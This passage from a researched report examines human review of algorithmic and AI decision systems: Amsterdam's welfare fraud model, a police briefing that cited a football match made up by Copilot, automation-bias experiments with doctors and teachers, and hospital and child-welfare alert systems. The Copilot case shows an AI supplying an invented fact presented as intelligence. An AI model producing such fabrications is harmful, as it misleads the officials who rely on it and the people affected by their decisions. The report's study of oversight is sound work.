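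The city chose to equalise the last row because it saw wrongful investigation as the main harm and thought every group should bear the same share of it. If the base rate differs between two groups, an imperfect model can't have the same precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate in both, by Bayes' rule. But a badly biased model can sometimes improve on several measures at once before it reaches that limit, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off when it argues that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

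In a first test on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which is rare. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

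The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved one. The gap between the two nationality groups nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew, which nobody had intended.

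#### Results of the pilot

In the summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model on real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations mostly rose, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

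A shift in the base rate probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model issued an alert at a score of 0.56. A score that meant a 56% probability at a base rate of 50% would mean only about 9% at a base rate of 7%. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but not necessarily the new bias.

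The city's own account is more favourable. According to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell, and the test for bias was inconclusive. The reported fall in false positives conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' findings, because more investigations with about the same success rate would mean more wrongful ones. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening in the pilot, so nobody knows whom they would have flagged that summer. The city could have compared the two methods directly if it had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

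According to both accounts, the responsible alderman stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. The city applied a less strict standard to its caseworkers, who continued to screen applications despite their measured bias. There is still a case for the stricter standard, because a model applies the same bias to every application, while caseworkers differ from one another and a manager can talk to them.

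An advisory council that included people on benefits had objected much earlier, in March 2022. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applications and more than half of the investigations found nothing, which is consistent with that estimate. The 3% may come from such investigations, in which case it leaves out any fraud the caseworkers missed. But the council's objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, and it would apply to a fairer model too.

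### A football match that never took place

Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city's safety advisory group, which relied heavily on West Midlands Police, advised against admitting any Maccabi supporters. After public criticism, the police gave the group a longer report for a meeting on 24 October. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

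No such match took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reported this to the home secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. The chief constable later confirmed the source in a letter to Parliament.

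The fictitious match can't have caused the original advice, since it first appeared eight days afterwards. However, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, officers had already used an AI search to gather some of the questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October. The claims were about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024. Cooke found that the police briefing on 16 October didn't repeat the letter's errors, but he added that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

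People made or worsened many of the other errors. The report said the Netherlands had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. The commanders had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". The report also said Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police knew of one person in the water, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal.

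Cooke and the committee both concluded that the force had suffered from confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing belief. An officer who already believes that a club's supporters are dangerous has little reason to look up a match that seems to confirm it. This makes the AI's contribution hard to isolate. The force also had real intelligence about danger, including reports that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors, so it might have recommended a ban without any false claims.

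#### Checks that failed

Checking West Ham's fixture list would have exposed the error in a minute, but each reader could assume that someone earlier had checked the report. Some of its material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence wasn't involved in writing it. The safety advisory group had asked for evidence strong enough to rely on but, in the committee's view, failed to challenge what it received.

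The error came to light when *The Sunday Times* asked Dutch police about the report in November and they did not recognise parts of it. On 1 December, the chief constable told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026, he said that the force didn't use AI and that the information came from a Google search. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that he hadn't known staff had used Copilot, since the use was unauthorised and those involved didn't tell him at first. An unenforced ban on AI tools can therefore make errors harder to trace, because it gives staff a reason to hide where a claim came from.

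The chief constable retired in January, as The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports, and the force apologised for the damage to its relations with the Jewish community. The IOPC, the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales, said in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of five people. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It said in its statement that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, which fits the group's second review but not the original advice of 16 October.

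Copilot supplied a statement that looked like any other fact in an intelligence report, whereas the false alerts in other sections came from systems meant to flag things for review. A newer model may invent fewer matches, but rarer errors can also get less scrutiny, and the report didn't show readers which sentences came from an AI search.

### The first alerts about COVID-19

The early detection of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan is a well-known success. Zhang Jixian, a doctor there, reported an unusual cluster of pneumonia by 27 December 2019. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice about it, which soon leaked onto social media.

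Shortly before midnight that day in Boston, when it was already midday on 31 December in Wuhan, an automated system called HealthMap issued an alert. HealthMap, which is run from Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and social media for signs of disease. It rated the report three out of five for seriousness, and its researchers took days to recognise how important it was. ProMED, a service whose reports human experts write and edit, published a more detailed warning within the hour. One of its editors had started work on it about four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact emailed her about the leaked notice. BlueDot, a Canadian company that combines software with human analysts, warned its clients on 31 December.

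The lead time depends on what the alert is compared with. HealthMap's alert came a month before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. It was less than an hour ahead of ProMED's published report and several days behind the doctor in Wuhan. It couldn't have been ahead of her, because the system detects outbreaks by scanning what people have written about them. It was useful because it quickly brought a local report to people who didn't read the language it was written in.

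The delays that followed were much longer than the time the software had saved. WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by the Wuhan commission on 31 December. WHO asked China for details the next day, received a reply on 3 January, and published its first full notice on 5 January. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, and that many countries then wasted February waiting to see what would happen. An alert a few hours sooner would hardly have shortened these delays.

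Still, institutions had some reason to wait for more evidence in the first days, because clusters of unexplained pneumonia often turn out to have ordinary causes, and nobody could tell from the 31 December alert whether this one would spread. But some useful responses didn't require certainty. Hospitals abroad could have started asking patients with pneumonia whether they had been to Wuhan, which would have wasted little effort if the alarm proved false.

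### Military warnings

Low-risk precautions are harder to find when another country is watching. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that faster warnings can commit leaders before they understand what is happening. Its author, Dennis Phua, was about to start a master's degree there. The commentary presents no data on any AI system.

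Phua distinguishes detecting an activity from interpreting it. AI can combine sensor data and flag unusual movements within seconds, but leaders still have to judge whether they are an exercise, a threat or an attack. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, all of Taiwan's sensors could have worked perfectly without settling that question.

Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. The cost rule from the section on statistical theory gives the same result, since preparing for an attack can be sensible even if the attack is unlikely. But if a government moves ships to keep its options open, its opponent may see this as preparation for war and respond in kind. The first government then treats that response as further evidence of hostile intent. The crisis can get worse in this way even if both governments act reasonably at each step.

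Phua cites two false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet system wrongly indicated incoming missiles, and in 1995, Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was an attack. In both cases, people had time to reassess, and nobody retaliated. Neither case involved modern AI, and Phua accepts that they don't show AI will cause similar crises. He suggests that before acting on a warning, leaders should ask whether the response is visible to others, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments, and whether it narrows their later options.

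The argument depends on what happens to the time that a faster system saves. If a warning arrives ten minutes earlier and the deadline for a response stays the same, leaders have ten more minutes to interpret it, so AI would reduce the danger. The danger grows if leaders feel obliged to respond as soon as the warning arrives, or if the opponent's forces also become faster. Phua acknowledges that quicker warnings can help and that delay is sometimes the greater risk. War games could test which effect is larger by giving some teams earlier alerts than others.

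### Which cases get investigated

Robodebt became a scandal because hundreds of thousands of people received letters they could dispute. If an agency's software overlooks a dangerous carer or a failing bank, nobody is notified. People may investigate the disaster afterwards, but they often don't learn that a system had scored the case without flagging it. The published record therefore contains many more false accusations than missed risks.

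Case reports also leave out most successes. If a police analyst had looked up the West Ham match, found nothing and deleted the sentence, there would have been no inquiry. For warnings, however, successes are overrepresented. HealthMap's alert about Wuhan is better known than its alerts about clusters that came to nothing.

The cases therefore show how these systems can fail, but not how often they do. Three scandals among ten systems would be an alarming failure rate, while three among 3,000 might be a lower rate than that of the caseworkers the systems replaced.

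To estimate a rate, researchers need a list of systems that doesn't depend on which ones caused a scandal. The Dutch register is a possible starting point because it includes systems that are in use, in development and, like Smart Check, out of use. An audit office could draw a random sample of systems from it and re-examine some of each system's cases, both those that triggered alerts and those that didn't. The sample would still miss any system that an agency had failed to register, and it would not have revealed an employee's unauthorised use of Copilot.

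## Experiments on people who review AI output

An inquiry like the one into the Birmingham police report can establish that nobody checked a false claim, but not how many people in the same position would have checked it. Experimenters can measure this by giving many people the same cases, with advice that the experimenters know to be right or wrong.

### Two ways to misuse advice

In the most informative design, each participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. If the first judgement and the advice differ and one of them is right, four results are possible.

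| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice |

Following bad advice is the usual sign of automation bias. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, under-reliance. An experiment that offers only wrong advice can't detect under-reliance, because a participant who ignores all the advice gets a perfect score.

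The rate at which people agree with a system does not show how often they accept its errors or reject its correct answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. Agreement that high can occur without any influence, since two observers working independently, each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, would agree on 82% of cases.

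### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

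| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. But both columns cover only readings made with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without one.

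*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

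| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group, they named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

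The trial doesn't show that doctors would be better off without ChatGPT. It had no unaided group, and the researchers chose the error rate of 50%. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time alone, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. The average gain from the advice is then

gain = (1 − e) × 10 − e × 20 percentage points

where e is the share of advice that is wrong. At 50%, as in half of the trial, the doctors lose five points. At 5% they gain 8.5, and they break even when a third of the advice is wrong. An experiment with planted errors can measure the loss from each wrong recommendation, but a hospital also needs to know how often its own system is wrong.

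*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that compared advice with a baseline. Correct advice reportedly made participants ten times as likely to decide correctly. This presumably refers to the odds, in which case a 50% chance of a correct decision would rise to 91%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

#### Does it matter that the advice comes from AI?

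People also accept bad advice from colleagues. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) therefore isolates the effect of the AI label. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong, because the pupil had either four of the five answers right and deserved an 8, or one right and deserved a 2. A list next to the exercise showed which answers were correct, so finding the error took only simple arithmetic.

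When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an algorithm had. The published 22% larger error comes from a regression, which puts the difference at 0.30 points, while the plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

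The label's effect is small compared with the teachers' general failure to fully correct the mark. The original error was three points, and even teachers who thought a colleague had made it removed only a little over half of it on average. People who see a number before making their own judgement tend to stay close to it, whoever it comes from. Replacing the AI with a human assistant would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

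The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of its effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was capable and responsible. Yet on average the teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the human colleague, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

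A fraud alert is a harsh judgement, so if the asymmetry holds outside grading, reviewers might correct false accusations less readily than they correct undeserved approvals. But grading a pupil differs greatly from investigating a benefit claim, and nobody has shown that the result applies to both.

### Rejecting good advice

A system can also be better than its reviewers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved deciding something, such as making a diagnosis or judging whether a review is fake. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

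When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most predate the widespread use of chatbots.

AI may still have helped the people in these experiments. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, explains that people usually improve with AI assistance but still do worse than the AI alone. It cites research on lung cancer scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI about 80%.

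Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had a similar result when they tested, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, whether access to a language model helped doctors with diagnosis. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 doctors was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have read a correct answer and rejected it, but others may never have asked the right question. A model given the whole vignette in a carefully written prompt has an advantage over one that a busy doctor asks about a single symptom.

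#### A reviewer who catches half the errors

The same reviewer can show both automation bias (accepting wrong AI answers) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) in one session. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer overturns half of the 100 wrong answers but also 10% of the 900 right ones. That corrects 50 errors and creates 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. To raise accuracy, this reviewer would have to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

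Reviewers need a way to tell which of the system's answers are wrong. Telling them to trust it more, or to trust it less, doesn't solve this problem, because with more trust they would create fewer errors but also correct fewer. The better the system is, the more accurate reviewers must be for their corrections to help.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own judgement. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, even though both could be based on the same features of the image.

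Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease, sees a shadow that raises the odds to 3 to 1, and reads an AI prediction that would by itself raise them to 4 to 1. If the shadow and the prediction were independent evidence, the combined odds would be 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, the true odds may be little more than 4 to 1, or 80%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can avoid errors such as counting the same evidence twice, it is usually better to leave a case entirely to the radiologist or entirely to the AI.

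In-Mind suggests that people override good systems because they want to contribute, underestimate AI's accuracy, and trust human advice more. The last reason doesn't fit the Greek teachers well, since they let the harsh mark stand more often when it seemed to come from an algorithm. In an experiment on online fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, partly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement.

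### Tests of the usual remedies

#### Training

The Pakistani trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Because all the doctors in the trial had the training, it doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. A trial that gave both right and wrong advice to trained and untrained doctors would settle this.

Training may also help people use good advice without helping them spot bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that doctors seem to benefit more from language models when they are also trained in AI. Such training would be worthwhile even if it left automation bias unchanged, provided the model is usually right.

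Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that in the Greek experiment, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to correct a harsh mark from the algorithm. Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgement goes wrong, and to practise challenging AI output. Her team is developing a course along these lines, which will also need to be tested.

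#### Explanations

An explanation could show a reviewer that the system has relied on something irrelevant, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations and very simple ones could both strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, point out that the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of explanations on the performance of people working with AI.

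Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to find out why. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants received advice from a machine-learning model, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the model's answer. The model was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear errors.

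The explanations made the model seem more transparent, which had opposing effects. Participants who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they considered the model more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong advice more often. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on people's use of right advice.

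The study therefore supports caution about explanations, but not a general case against them. Its account of the causes is also less secure than its random design suggests, because participants were randomly assigned to see explanations but not to trust the model. They answered the questions about trust after finishing all 12 cars, so following the model often may have led some of them to report more trust in it.

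An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it against something other than the model. Reviewers could check the concrete situations that Claude Opus 5 had to give in the Model Spec test this way. They can't do the same with a list of how much each feature of a car mattered, because they have no independent source for the right weights. Romeo and Conti similarly recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the answer themselves, since more effort on verification reduces the harm from wrong advice.

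#### Confidence displays

A system could also tell the reviewer which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display as a "nudge", a small change in how people see their options. In the experiment, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

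Doctors with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging, though the true benefit could be very small. The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The traffic light was also more than a nudge, because it gave the doctors a second opinion from three other models. Those models may have easily spotted the errors that the researchers planted in otherwise good advice. Real errors could be harder to spot, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake would make the doctor more confident in it.

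The 7.6 points are an average over all six vignettes, half of which contained flawed advice. A display that makes doctors more suspicious can raise that average even if they also reject some sound advice. If the advice were flawed in only one case out of 20, the same suspicion could do more harm than good.

In the fact-checking experiment, participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. This can be a sensible use of time if the confidence is well calibrated. For example, if the AI is right in 99% of the cases it marks as certain, a reviewer can reasonably focus on the others. But confident errors are dangerous because people check confident answers least.

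#### Judging before seeing the advice

If people stay too close to the first number they see, an institution could ask for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice, using a task about choosing healthier ingredients. Together, these methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an institution that chooses software by staff satisfaction may reject the most effective designs.

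Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. Campagner and colleagues call this self-anchoring and found a high level of it in their MRI study, with a score of 6.94. By their formula, this appears to mean that the odds of keeping a wrong first answer against right advice were about seven times the odds of switching to the right one. Answering first therefore suits tasks at which people are better than the system, but may lead them to keep wrong answers when the system is better.

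#### Warnings

A warning is the easiest remedy, and its wording seems to matter. Vicente and Matute had 175 students classify pictures of tissue samples as healthy or diseased by the colour of most of the cells, a task that people do well unaided. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong in a consistent way. One group read that the AI was 20% wrong, another read that it was 80% correct, and a third received no information. Students who read about the errors followed bad advice less often than those who read about the accuracy, although the two statements mean the same thing. An earlier study by Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings on a different task, so this effect may not be reliable.

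In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. The main test came after participants had worked with the AI, when they classified 25 more samples without it. Those who had used a biased AI tended to repeat its mistakes, and the warning reduced this. This matters for institutions that plan to fall back on human judgement if a system fails, because staff may by then have learned the system's errors.

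Vicente and Matute's warning reduced the errors caused by a faulty AI, but in a third experiment, participants with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than a group that never had the AI.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Better systems make fewer errors, and people search differently when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

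Part of the reason is that people who rarely find errors give up sooner. If one output in ten is wrong and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer who never misses an error finds one every 50 minutes on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the same reviewer finds one every 83 hours. Few people, even diligent reviewers, can stay alert through two working weeks of finding nothing, and a manager who measures how much they review will probably discourage them from trying.

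When errors are rarer, fewer may still get through in total. At the miss rates in that experiment, reviewers would miss 35 tools if 1,000 images contained 500, and three if they contained ten. Improving the system is therefore still worthwhile, but an institution can't assume that a reviewer who caught 93% of errors in a pilot will catch the same share once errors are rare.

Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers had no AI to rely on. When reviewers do have one, their trust in it adds to the problem. Earlier reviews described by Romeo and Conti found that people check a system less when they think it is highly reliable, and that a heavy workload makes them turn to other tasks. People are also more likely to accept an output when it is harder to verify. A reviewer with a full queue, a reliable system and long case files faces all of these pressures.

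### From experiments to real work

Experimenters include many errors to have enough to measure. In the Pakistani trials, half the advice given to the error groups was flawed, and in the Greek experiment every mark was wrong. Participants who notice that the advice is often bad may become more suspicious than they would be at work. In this respect, the experiments could understate automation bias in institutions with good systems.

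Other features of these experiments could make them overstate how often reviewers miss AI errors. The doctors treated fictitious patients, so a wrong diagnosis hurt nobody. A doctor who may have to explain a real death has much stronger reasons to check. The participants who judged used cars finished in about 14 minutes on average and never learned whether they had been right. Each Greek teacher marked a single exercise, and the reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity.

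Written vignettes also remove much of what a doctor could use to catch an error. Someone has already selected the facts, and the doctor can't question the patient or notice that they look sicker than described. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used such static cases.

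Newer models could also change the results. The two Pakistani trials used ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, both older than GPT-6 Astra. Since the researchers planted the errors, the model's age matters less here than in a test of accuracy. But a newer model's own errors may be subtler than planted ones, and its reputation may lead people to check less.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that found no sign of doctors simply copying a chatbot called PreA. The trial compared the notes of doctors who had help from PreA with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper treats this as compelling evidence against direct copying, but the notes could also look alike because the chatbot usually suggested what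 the doctors would have written anyway. In that case, the trial tells us little about what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

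## Human oversight in practice, in law and in system design

### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software keeps a large record of how staff respond to alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs. It may show an alert, which the doctor can follow or override. Most of these checks use fixed rules, not AI, but as with any alert, the doctor has to decide within seconds whether it matters.

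Doctors override most medication alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review from 2018, puts the override rate for allergy alerts at over 90%. In one study it covers, doctors at two university hospitals overrode 1,183 of 1,302 allergy alerts, with no significant difference between the hospitals. For drug interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counts 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95%. The inpatient departments had more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

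An override can be the right decision, so Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, set out to review whether overrides were justified as well as how common they were. The override rate alone doesn't show whether a doctor is careful or has stopped reading the alerts. At one academic medical centre, doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. At that rate, 80 of every 1,000 alerts matter. A doctor with perfect judgement would follow those 80 and override the other 920. A doctor who overrode alerts at random could have the same 92% override rate but would follow only about six of the 80 that matter.

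Some doctors seem closer to the second case. When researchers assessed 307 of the Saudi alerts, drug allergy alerts were the type that staff had most often overridden wrongly, risking reactions as serious as anaphylactic shock. At two other large hospitals, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share that doctors followed fell by about a quarter. Alert fatigue could explain this, but so could less accurate alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that doctors apply to true alerts too. The fatigue may also spread from one type of alert to another. If so, staff may ignore an accurate AI alert that a hospital adds to software full of poor ones.

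The centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%. Doctors accepted the new alerts more readily, but that doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed. Even if the redesign kept every significant alert, about two-thirds of the remaining 12 per admission would still be insignificant.

### A child-welfare hotline with wrong scores

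Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk model in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, reduces hundreds of items of data to a score from 1 to 20. Calls with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home are labelled "mandatory", but a worker can still close such a case with a supervisor's approval.

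A technical fault then caused the live system to read some of the data as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant showing staff false information about children in danger.

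| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Wrongly shown as "mandatory" | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

The workers were good at spotting danger that the displayed score understated. Among calls that should have carried the "mandatory" label, they investigated about the same share regardless of how low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

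The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated, but more than half of the calls wrongly labelled "mandatory" still led to an investigation. Not all of these investigations were mistakes, since workers investigated about 45% of calls overall and a score just under the limit can be a good reason to visit a family. Still, the county's families were less protected from false alarms than children were from missed risks.

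De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland that found nearly the reverse. When human errors distorted sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh and were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers may mainly correct the kind of error they most fear making. A hotline worker may fear overlooking an abused child, while a judge may fear an unjust sentence. If so, an institution needs to know which kind of error its own staff tend to correct before it relies on them to catch both.

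De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, which the model had not processed, and they could still find the correct data in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the displayed scores were also right or nearly right, which made the task somewhat easier.

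Agreement with the study's "correct" score is only indirect evidence of good judgement, because that score is the one the model would have given without the fault, and the model can still be wrong about a family. The figures on services are closer to a real outcome, but they exist only for families the workers chose to investigate.

### Whether oversight rules give false security

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is much more pessimistic about human review. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Under many of them, an algorithm is acceptable only if a person makes the decision. In Canada, for example, a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system.

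Green argues that human oversight policies are a weak safeguard, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. But agencies and vendors can still point to the safeguard, which makes it easier to adopt a system that is faulty or should not be used for the task at all. When something goes wrong, they can blame the employee who approved the output. A weak safeguard can therefore be worse than none if, without it, the agency would have had to defend the system itself.

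The Allegheny results are good evidence against the first step, at least for reviewers who have information that the system lacks. The hotline workers had the call and the original records. The people who judged used cars in the experiment on explanations had little beyond the features the model used, and the Dutch civil servant who reviewed childcare claims was given a high score but no reason for it. The additional information a reviewer has seems a better guide to whether review will work than the presence of a human "in the loop".

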